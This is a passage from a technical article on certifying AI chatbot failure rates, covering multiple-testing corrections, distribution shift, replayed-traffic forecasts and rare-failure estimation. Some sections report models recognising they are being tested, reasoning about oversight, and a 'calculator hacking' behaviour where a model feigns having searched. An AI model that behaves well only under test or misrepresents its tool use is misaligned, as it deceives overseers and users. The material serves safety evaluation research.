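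Separate bounds also become unreliable when a company chooses which ones to report after seeing the results. If the company's 20 categories all have failure rates just above 0.3%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no failures in testing. The company could then advertise a bound of 0.3% for that category, which would be false. *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm* (2024) makes the same objection to separate intervals for the most popular answers in a survey. Joint bounds solve this problem because when all of them are true, any that the company selects are also true.

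*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which a bound must hold in 95% of the tests in which its category is selected. This standard is unworkable for categories selected because they had no failures. Their observed failure count is always zero, whatever their true failure rates, so only a bound of 100% would be certain to meet the standard.

Joint bounds also don't cover a category that someone invents after the test. For example, the company could define "failures unlike the eight we saw", which by construction would have no failures in the test. That category isn't on the original list, so neither 0.060% nor 0.049% applies to it, but the 0.144% bound on the total rate still does.

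### No false claims, or only a small share of them?

The corrections so far control the familywise error rate, the chance of making even one false claim. Testers can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of false claims among those made. They often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value here is the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the category were exactly at its limit. Testers find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iδ/K, then make the claims for the i smallest p-values.

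This is a poor standard for a safety certificate, because a developer can dilute false claims with easy ones. Suppose 20 serious categories have failure rates just above the limit, and the developer adds 380 trivial categories that are certain to pass. Benjamini–Hochberg gives each serious category nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the developer has about a 62% chance of certifying at least one. Yet on average only about 0.25% of the developer's claims are false, far below the permitted 5%. With Bonferroni, the chance of certifying any of the serious categories is at most 0.25%.

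*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that corrections are unnecessary for separate claims about individual hypotheses. This is right for a customer who cares only about data leaks and chose that category before the test. But a regulator who approves a chatbot because all 20 bounds are acceptable relies on every bound, so the familywise guarantee is appropriate.

False discovery control is better suited to deciding what to investigate. If a developer screens 1,000 categories for signs of trouble and picks 50 for closer testing, two or three false alarms waste a little effort, but with a stricter rule the developer might miss real problems.

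## Does the bound hold when deployment inputs differ from test inputs?

A bound from a held-out test applies to the mix of inputs in that test, which customers will rarely match exactly. The tester can often correct the bound if only the frequencies of the inputs change, but this correction doesn't work if the chance of failure on each input also changes or if customers send inputs that the test never contained.

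### Reweighting the test

Under covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change while p(x), the chance of failure on input x, stays the same. Let t(x) be the share of input x in the test distribution and d(x) its share in deployment. The importance weight is w(x) = d(x)/t(x). Then

deployment failure rate = Σ d(x)·p(x) = Σ t(x)·w(x)·p(x).

The first expression defines the deployment rate, and the second replaces d(x) with t(x)·w(x). The deployment rate is therefore the average of w(x)·p(x) over the test distribution, so test cases provide information about it. The replacement fails for any input that can occur in deployment but not in the test, because its weight would be infinite.

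If no weight exceeds B, the deployment failure rate is at most B times the test failure rate. After n tests without a failure, the deployment failure rate is below about 3B/n with 95% confidence.

Suppose requests for another customer's data make up 1% of the company's test and 10% of deployment. Their weight is 10, and the weight of all other questions is 90%/99%, or 0.91. With 10,000 tests and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03% for the test mix and 0.30% for deployment. No valid method can give a much lower deployment bound from these results. A chatbot that failed on 2.95% of requests for another customer's data and on nothing else would have a deployment failure rate of 0.295%, but it would have a 5% chance of passing all 100 of those requests in the test.

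Adding tests in categories that have few tests relative to their share of deployment lowers the bound quickly. If category c has n_c tests and a failure rate of p_c, the probability of seeing no failures is at most e^(−Σ n_c·p_c), so a test with no failures shows with 95% confidence that Σ n_c·p_c is below 3. The deployment failure rate is then below 3 times the largest value of d_c/n_c, where d_c is the category's share of deployment. Adding 900 data requests with no failures to the 100 already tested lowers the bound to 0.03%. Reaching the same bound by drawing more questions in the original proportions would take 90,000 extra tests.

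### Bounding each category separately

Multiplying by B makes the bound unnecessarily loose when the failures occur on inputs with low weights. Suppose eight of the 10,000 answers misquote the refund policy and all 100 data requests pass. The bound for the test mix is 0.144%. Multiplying it by 10 gives 1.44%, which allows for the possibility that all eight failures were data requests, although none were.

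The company can instead bound each category at 97.5% confidence and combine the results using the deployment shares. The bound is 3.62% for data requests, with no failures in 100, and 0.159% for other questions, with eight in 9,900. Together they give

10% · 3.62% + 90% · 0.159% = 0.51%.

These two bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, whatever the traffic mix. If data requests grow to 20% of traffic next month, the company can recompute the total as 0.85% without running another test.

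This assumes that each category's failure rate is the same in deployment as in the test. If customers' requests for data are more persuasive than those in the test, the failure rate in that category may differ, and adjusting for the category's share of inputs won't correct for that. Narrower categories make the assumption safer but leave fewer tests in each one.

### Turning weighted data back into a binomial test

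Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use rejection sampling to avoid weighted averages altogether.

1. Keep each test case with probability w(x)/B and discard it otherwise.
2. Count the failures among the kept cases.
3. Compute the exact binomial bound from the kept cases alone.

The method works because the chance of drawing input x and keeping it is t(x)·w(x)/B, which equals d(x)/B. Kept inputs therefore occur in the same proportions as in deployment. On average, n/B cases remain. From its 10,000 tests, the company keeps all 100 data requests and about 900 other questions, which matches the deployment mix of 10% and 90%.

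| Method | Bound with no failures | Bound with eight failures, none on data requests |
|---|---|---|
| B times the test bound | 0.30% | 1.44% |
| Separate category bounds | 0.40% | 0.51% |
| Rejection sampling | about 0.30% | 0.30% if it keeps no failure, 0.47% if it keeps one |

Rejection sampling keeps none of the eight failures 47% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time. The tester has to accept the first draw, because redrawing until the failures disappear would break the guarantee. The weights depend only on the inputs, so she can do the sampling before anyone grades the cases, and then only 1,000 cases need grading instead of 10,000.

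Park and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers that return a set of possible labels and fail if the true one is missing. The target failure rate was 10%. In one experiment, they trained on images in six styles and deployed on one style at a time. A method that ignored the shift left out the true label for 36% of infographics. A method equivalent to multiplying by B met the target in every case, but it returned an average of 142 of the 345 possible labels for sketches. Rejection sampling, with weights estimated by a classifier, met the target for sketches with an average of 28 labels.

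### The effective sample size

The weighted estimate of the deployment rate is the average over the test cases of the weight times the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. It is right on average, but a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. If failures are rare and equally likely on all inputs, its variance is larger than that of an ordinary test by a factor of the average squared weight. Kish's effective sample size expresses this loss as

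n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the company's 10,000 tests it is 5,500. According to *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which credits the result to Cortes and colleagues, the variance of the weights equals the exponentiated 2-Rényi divergence minus 1. The exponentiated divergence is a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions. Here the variance is 0.82.

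The effective sample size helps judge the precision of an estimate, but it can't replace n in the rule of three. Substituting it would give a bound of 3/5,500, or 0.055%. A chatbot that fails on 0.6% of data requests and on nothing else has a deployment failure rate of 0.06%, which is above that bound, yet it passes the whole test about 55% of the time. The bound is too low because the effective sample size averages over all inputs, while these failures occur only on inputs with high weights and few test cases.

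Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give upper and lower bounds for weights with a known maximum, and guarantees for unbounded weights whose average square is finite. The average squared weight matters because it limits the variance of the weighted outcomes. Putting it into Bennett's inequality gives a margin of

√(2·E[w²]·ln(1/δ)/n) + B·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

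For the company's clean test, this bound is 3.4%, more than ten times the 0.30% from the exact method. Like Hoeffding's bound, it allows for far more variation than rare failures can produce.

The requirement that the average squared weight be finite can fail even for ordinary-looking data. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) analyzes the case where an input feature follows a bell curve in both distributions. If the feature's variance in deployment is at least twice its variance in the test, the average squared weight is infinite. The test then contains too few of the extreme inputs found in deployment, and the weighted estimate can look stable for a long time before one appears in the test.

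### When the weights are estimates

The company knows how often data requests occur in its test, but it must estimate their share of deployment inputs. Suppose it estimates 9% when the true share is 10%, and the chatbot fails on 3% of data requests and no other inputs. With more test cases, the weighted estimate approaches 0.27%, but the true failure rate is 0.30%. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, separate this bias from sampling error. A larger test shrinks the sampling error but not the bias, so a bound that treats estimated weights as exact may fall below the true rate more often as the test grows.

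The bound can also allow for error in the weights. Suppose the company looks at 1,000 recent messages, without needing to grade the chatbot's answers, and finds that 100 are data requests. The true share of data requests is then below 12.0% with 97.5% confidence. If the company uses 12.0% as the share and 97.5% confidence for the failure counts, the bound after a clean test rises from 0.30% to 0.44%. The new figure has 95% confidence by the union bound.

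Park and colleagues generalise this idea to inputs without obvious categories. They train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs, divide the inputs into ten bins by its score, and compute an interval for the weight in each bin. The bound then uses the worst case within those intervals, with the highest weights for failures and the lowest for passes. This kept the failure rate between 4.9% and 7.8% on all nine shifts in their experiments, below the 10% target. A version that treated the binned weights as exact missed the target on three shifts, with failure rates of 10.3% to 10.7%.

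The guarantee still relies on the weights being nearly constant within each bin. In general, the number of bins needed to ensure this grows exponentially with the number of input features, so using ten bins is a heuristic.

Certificates from 2026 make the remaining assumptions more explicit. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove that the error caused by wrong weights is at most the average weight error times half the range of the failure rate across inputs. In the company's case, the average weight error is 0.02 and half the range is 1.5%, so the limit is 0.03 percentage points, which equals the gap between 0.27% and 0.30%. If the chatbot failed equally often on every kind of question, wrong weights would cause no error. Their certificate also includes a term for changes in the failure rate on a given input, and they point out that its size can't be determined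 from unlabelled deployment data. Enabe and Provasi met this problem in an experiment where their certificate failed, and the failures correlated with how much the mix of true answers had changed.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a question-answering system that must answer at least a set share of deployment questions while keeping its error rate below a limit. They prove that a tester who knows only the largest possible weight can't, in general, do as well as one who knows the exact weights, however much data she has. Certification becomes possible again if she divides the inputs into groups in advance and the weights are constant within each group.

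In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the certificate with exact weights certified a system in 583, while the one that allows for error in estimated weights did so in only 8. Neither produced any false certificates. Treating estimated weights as exact produced significantly too many false certificates in 662 settings. The audit is strong evidence against treating them as exact, but it also suggests that a method that allows for the error will often certify nothing.

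### Predicting failure rates from replayed traffic

A developer with an existing service can reduce the difference between test and deployment inputs by testing the new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

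1. Draw user turns at random from recent conversations with the current model, and remove everything after each one.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use automated graders to measure how often the responses fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving users about tool use.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

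For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the rates after release, though they updated their software in the meantime. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they made the comparison retrospectively. Across the 60 combinations of model and category, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For forbidden content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

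Simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as replaying traffic did. Replayed traffic gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was clearer in the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, where it gave the better forecast in 8. These comparisons are a better guide to the method's value than the 0.91 correlation, because a high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

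The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Sampling error can't plausibly explain this gap, since two failures in 100,000 tests would give an exact 95% bound of 6.3 per 100,000, far below the actual rate.

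To find the cause of the prediction errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. This kept the mix of conversations the same, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the test software and the real service. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Matching the inputs was therefore the easier part, and a tester who reweights them carefully may still be testing a slightly different system from the one deployed.

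The study also found that rates drift after release. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. A certificate based on last month's traffic therefore needs a date and regular checks.

Outside testers can't normally replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but far too rough for a bound.

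The number of conversations limits even perfect replay. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replayed ones. The chance is about 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this with importance weights on the inputs. Weighting a model's possible outputs is a separate technique for very low rates.

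### A changed mix and a changed relation

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared two kinds of change in one experiment. Their programs sorted user requests by intent and gave no answer when confidence was below a threshold. The aim was to certify that at least 90% of the answers given were correct. The researchers tested each of five trained models 30 times, splitting the data differently each time.

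In the first kind of change, requests that matched none of the known intents rose to 30% of traffic. This changed the mix of true labels, but requests with a given label were still like the test requests with that label. The same identity applies, with weights that depend on the label instead of the input.

| Threshold chosen using | Share of answers correct | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
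| The original test mix | 75.3% | not reported |
| Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Exact weights restored the guarantee, but the programs answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, they answered more requests, but the share of correct answers fell below the target.

For the second kind of change, the researchers left the inputs alone and turned some confident, correct answers into errors. This could happen to the chatbot if the company shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14. Customers would send the same questions and get the same answers, but many of those answers would now be wrong. Because the inputs haven't changed, every importance weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect.

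Only new labels helped. When 5% of these answers became errors, choosing a new threshold from fresh labelled data restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. When 10% became errors, the method could not certify any threshold. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time when 5% of traffic was labelled.

The company's best protection against such changes is to know when they happen. It controls its refund policy, so it can require a new test whenever the policy changes. Changes in the outside world, such as a court ruling that makes standard advice wrong, are harder to notice. The bound also depends on the grader's error rates staying the same, and these can change if a new mix of deployment inputs leads to more of the failures the grader misses.

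### Inputs that were not in the test

If the test contains no questions in Welsh, it provides no evidence about how the chatbot answers them. The only safe assumption is that the chatbot always fails on such inputs. If they make up a share u of deployment inputs, the failure rate in deployment is at most u plus the reweighted bound for everything else. To claim a failure rate of 0.1%, the company must show that u is well below 0.1%.

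The company can estimate u, the share of messages outside the categories that the test covered, without grading any answers. If 6,000 randomly chosen customer messages all fall into those categories, u is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. The company can also have the chatbot refuse messages outside those categories or pass them to a person, but the filter that detects these messages then needs its own bound on how often it lets them through.

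### Attackers who search for failures

An attacker chooses inputs because they make the system fail. Suppose one sequence of characters makes the chatbot reveal customer data, and it occurs once in a billion ordinary messages. It has almost no effect on the failure rate and almost certainly won't appear in a test of three million messages. An attacker who finds it can send it every time, which gives that input a weight of up to a billion. If B is a billion, 3B/n is 1,000, which places no limit on the failure rate because a rate can't exceed 1.

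A low failure rate slows down an attacker who tries ordinary messages at random. At one failure in a million, she needs a million attempts on average. But most attackers learn from each response or use software to guide the search. Park and colleagues report that a standard image classifier was wrong on 99.97% of images after an attack program changed each pixel value by at most 0.01.

They then adapted the classifier using unlabelled examples of the attacked images. This reduced its error rate to 28%, and their label sets met the 10% target. The guarantee holds against that attack program, but the attacker can write another program for the adapted classifier.

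A tester can make a narrower claim by sampling attackers instead of messages. She could draw 300 people at random from a stated group, such as professional security testers, and give each a day to make the chatbot leak data. If they work independently and none succeeds, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of people in that group would succeed in a day. The claim doesn't cover more skilled attackers or longer attempts, and it no longer applies once someone publishes a method that works.

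### Changed tools and instructions

New instructions, a new search tool or a different version of the refund database can change p(x) for every input. The tester then has a different system, and the safe course is to start counting again, as Littlewood recommends after a repair.

Agents are especially hard to test under realistic conditions because each step can depend on files, websites and earlier actions. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model, comparing real and imitated sessions, mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had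 the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Even realistic test sessions may give the wrong failure rate. A service outage that occurs in one of every 10,000 sessions would be almost undetectable by the second model, but such outages could cause most of an agent's failures if the agent handles them badly. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that doesn't exist yet.

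### Systems that recognise a test

A system could also pass three million tests and fail on its first day in service if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. The signs of a test are part of the input, so if every test case has them and no customer's message does, the test contains none of the inputs the system will receive in deployment.

Current models can often distinguish tests from deployment. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier runs and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9–100% of runs from conventional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, the model's written reasoning included discussion of how it was being overseen in 62–76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

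Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it. But according to the researchers' monitor, reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations. Replayed conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests, and all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real traffic.

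Low detection rates are still not enough for a certificate. The failure rates in testing and deployment can differ by as much as the best possible detector's flag rates differ between the two. If one detector cannot tell test inputs from deployment inputs, a better one still might. To certify a failure rate of 0.1% on this basis, the tester would have to show that no detector, including any the system itself has learned, could flag the two at rates that differ by even 0.1 percentage points.

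## Can failure rates too low for direct testing be estimated?

A test of 1,000 responses will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Newer methods can estimate such rates from a similar number of responses by concentrating on the ones most likely to fail. However, these methods usually lack the guarantee that a held-out test provides. If a method's assumptions about failures are wrong, its estimate can be far too low without any sign of it in the results.

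Most of these methods estimate p(x), the failure probability for a single prompt x, so a bound on the average failure rate still depends on how many prompts the tester samples.

### Sampling from a model altered to fail

In importance sampling over responses, the tester draws responses from a version of the model that she has altered to fail more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the original model gives response y with probability P(y) and the altered one with probability Q(y), each failure counts as w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) failures. The estimate from n responses is

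p(x) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(y), summed over the responses that fail.

This estimate is right on average for the same reason that the estimate from reweighted inputs is, as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. The weights are easy to compute for a language model because it calculates the probability of each token as it generates a response, and the product of these is the probability of the response.

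Suppose the original chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 100,000 responses, and the altered one does so 10% of the time. For simplicity, suppose every dangerous answer is 10,000 times as likely from the altered chatbot. The tester draws 1,000 responses from the altered chatbot and finds 104 dangerous ones. Each counts with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is (104 × 1/10,000)/1,000, or 1.04 in 100,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 9%. Sampling the original chatbot directly would take about 11 million responses to be as precise.

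Suppose the original chatbot also gives a second kind of dangerous answer, nine times in 100,000, which the altered model never produces. The true rate is now ten in 100,000, but the estimate stays near one in 100,000, with the same narrow error bars. More samples would narrow the error bars further without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

An altered model that can produce the second kind of answer, but does so only once in ten million responses, hardly helps. The estimate is right on average, but 99.99% of runs with 1,000 responses contain no answer of that kind and give the same low figure. In the remaining runs, one such answer has a weight of 900 and raises the estimate to about 90%.

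Grading errors can instead make the estimate too high. An ordinary safe answer has a weight of about 1.1 in this example, because both models usually give one. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer out of 1,000, the estimate rises by 0.11 percentage points, about 110 times the rate of the first kind of failure. The tester should therefore check flagged responses with large weights by hand.

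### How accurate importance sampling has been

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests described earlier. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter each model. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but these failures resemble the original model's less, which makes the weights more variable. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 responses with the failure rate in 10,000 direct samples.

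The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The savings were largest for the rarest failures. This was also true when the researchers measured how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in response to ordinary but leading questions.

However, the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, where the method would be most useful. The direct estimates are also imprecise at the lowest rates. One failure in 10,000 responses is compatible with any rate between about 0.0003% and 0.056%. The results therefore support the method at rates that direct testing can measure, but not the paper's lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request.

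The estimates also varied greatly with a request's wording. The researchers had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in the wording with the highest estimate.

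Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) combined importance sampling with extrapolation in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They compared a model before and after safety training, and built versions that reversed the training's effect to varying degrees. They then labelled responses from one version that failed often, and calculated how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changed with the degree of reversal. Extending this trend in a straight line gives an estimate for the trained model. For instance, if 10% of responses fail and the rate drops tenfold with each step back towards the trained model, the estimated rate after four steps is one in 100,000.

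With up to about 1,000 labelled responses per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate on short pieces of code, where failures took only one form. Longer pieces failed in several ways, and the altered model didn't always reproduce them all. On these, importance sampling produced some large errors where the straight line did not.

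Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, found that estimates can be much too low when the sampling concentrates on too narrow a kind of failure. They set up two methods of this type, including the one from Angell and colleagues, to find highly toxic stories written by a small language model. They then reused the same samples with a lower threshold, so that milder stories also counted as failures. The true rate rose to about 29 in 100,000, but the two estimates were 58% and 61% too low.

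### Keeping and multiplying promising responses

Splitting methods avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. They save effort by stopping some responses early and continuing others several times. Huber and Kim introduced the weighted-ensemble version in 1996 for physical simulations, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models.

1. Start many responses to the same prompt and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
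2. After a few tokens, group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Copy partial responses in small groups and drop some in large ones, so that each group has about the same number. Divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Continue all the responses with the original model, and repeat the grouping at later points.
5. When the responses are complete, add up the weights of those that fail.

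Suppose a tester starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them soon look risky. The tester makes 500 copies from these ten, each with a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and keeps 500 of the others. If five of the risky copies end in failure and no other response does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. A direct test of 1,000 responses would miss a failure this rare about 90% of the time. But the 500 copies share only ten beginnings, so the estimate is less precise than it would be if they were independent.

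The estimate is right on average no matter how the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it vary more from run to run. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping toxic stories, using 14,336 samples per run. The rate was 12.4 per million in an earlier direct test of about a million samples.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Difference from direct test | Standard deviation between runs, per million |
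|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, two best groupings shown | 12.5 and 12.9 | 1% and 4% | 21 and 20 |
| Splitting, grouped by toxicity so far | 18.6 | 50% | 48 |
| Splitting, random groups | 21.4 | 73% | 70 |
| Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 35% | 37 |

The two best groupings used the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) early in the response and the toxicity score later.

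The differences of 1% and 4% overstate the accuracy of splitting. The direct test found only about 13 failures, so its 95% interval runs from 6.6 to 21.2 per million, which includes every average in the table except the one for random groups. The standard deviations show that even with the best groupings, the typical error of a single run was larger than the rate itself. By the paper's calculation, these groupings only halved the number of samples needed compared with direct testing, and the two worst groupings increased it.

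For three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, averages of five splitting runs differed from direct estimates by 14%, 16% and 26%. Averages of five direct tests of the same size would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. These failures were common enough to measure by ordinary sampling, occurring in 0.25% to 3.8% of responses. The method's advantage is more convincing after the change in toxicity threshold, where the splitting estimates were within 1% to 14% of the new rate because the samples had come from the original model throughout.

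*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to random inputs instead of random responses. It estimated how often an input would make a small model output one particular token, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method calculates the probability of reaching a distant level by multiplying the chances of reaching each level from the one before. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million.

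The method fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, rather than working with text. It draws samples from this distribution and keeps those closest to producing the chosen token. It then makes slightly varied copies of these and repeats the selection and copying with a higher threshold. The fitted distribution only approximates the real one, so the estimate can be wrong on average, unlike one from the weighted ensemble.

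In tests, this method was less biased than the best earlier method on models with one and four layers, and about as accurate on a model with two. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as scoring for safety often should. Other methods searched directly for inputs that produced the token, but they often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

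### Forecasting the worst prompt

The worst prompt among a million will probably have a higher p(x) than the worst among 1,000. Jones and colleagues forecast how much higher by extrapolating from the largest values of p(x) in a small evaluation.

Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−b), so ln(−ln Q(n)) = ln C − b · ln n.

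The second equation is linear in ln n. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest values of p(x) in the evaluation and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p(x) above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p(x) above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast p(x) of the worst prompt is about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

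The assumption comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, and the straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and by how well it works in their experiments.

The tests of the forecasts used four Claude models and 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, p(x) was the probability that the model would respond to prompt x with one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. The evaluations used 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the simulated deployments used 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many.

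Across these settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Of the forecasts for 90,000 prompts made from only 900, 86% were within a factor of ten. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of worst-prompt forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

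The choice of tail model greatly affects the forecast's accuracy. When Jones and colleagues forecast the share of prompts above a given p(x), their method was typically off by a factor of about six. A bell curve fitted to the transformed probabilities of all the evaluation prompts was typically off by a factor of several thousand.

A smaller experiment measured p(x) from repeated responses by Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any response that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst p(x) would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure p(x) with less computation. They used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. However, the split was random, so versions of most requests appeared in both parts, which made this easier than predicting results for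 new requests.

The forecasts also assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they have no error bars. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the chatbot fail. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, and the other prompts may give no hint of the problem. A deployment of 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one prompt with the phrase.

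### Lower bounds from the model's own probabilities

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* presents a method that bounds p(x) without sampling error. It treats the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. The method searches the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. When a partial response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the method adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total.

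If a model starts with a certain phrase 0.1% of the time and then continues with a harmful sentence 5% of the time, p(x) is at least 0.005%. The search can miss other harmful branches, which makes the total too low, so the total is a lower bound on p(x) as long as the grader is right about the partial responses. A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but can't certify that it is safe.

The paper compares this method with exact binomial intervals at the same computing budget of 1,000 tokens. For one request to a small Llama model, the binomial interval ran from 0 to 5.2%, while the search gave a lower bound of four in ten million for p(x). The binomial upper limit was high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 short responses. Together, the two results bound p(x) from above and below, but the bounds are about five orders of magnitude apart.

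Some of the lower bounds are too small to matter. For a request to Phi-4, the bound was about two in 100 trillion, or about one failure every 1,200 years at 100 million uses a day.

To get an upper bound, the tester would have to find and check enough safe responses to account for nearly all of the probability. This is easy if the chatbot can only answer "yes" or "no", because the model's probability for the wrong answer is p(x). But a long answer can take so many forms that even thousands of checked responses may cover only a tiny share of the probability.

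### Estimates and certificates

Importance sampling and the weighted ensemble can also give lower bounds. Their estimates are never negative and, if the grader raises no false alarms, do not exceed the true rate on average. By Markov's inequality, an estimate then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true rate, so dividing it by 20 gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, an estimate of 1.04 in 100,000 gives a lower bound of 0.52 in a million for p(x). The bound remains valid even if the altered model misses some kinds of failure.

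There is no similar shortcut for an upper bound. Suppose each long response has a one-in-a-million chance of being randomly labeled a failure. If no single response is likely, the model's total failure rate will be very close to one in a million. If a tester examines any 1,000 different responses, however she finds them, there is a 99.9% chance that all of them are safe. To rule out this failure rate with 95% confidence, she would need about three million responses, the same as in a direct test.

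Real failures are probably not scattered like this. They tend to resemble one another and to show early signs, which is why these methods can work with so few samples. But we can't assume this when certifying an unknown system.

A developer can therefore use a high estimate as a reason to delay a release, after checking the failures behind it. A low estimate is weaker evidence and should appear next to the upper bound from a direct test, not in place of it.

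Most of these methods require more access than an outside tester can usually get. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and responses. It uses splitting over prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another language model, and the paper warns that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

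All of the results in the table depend on the grader.

| Method | What it provides | What else must hold | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
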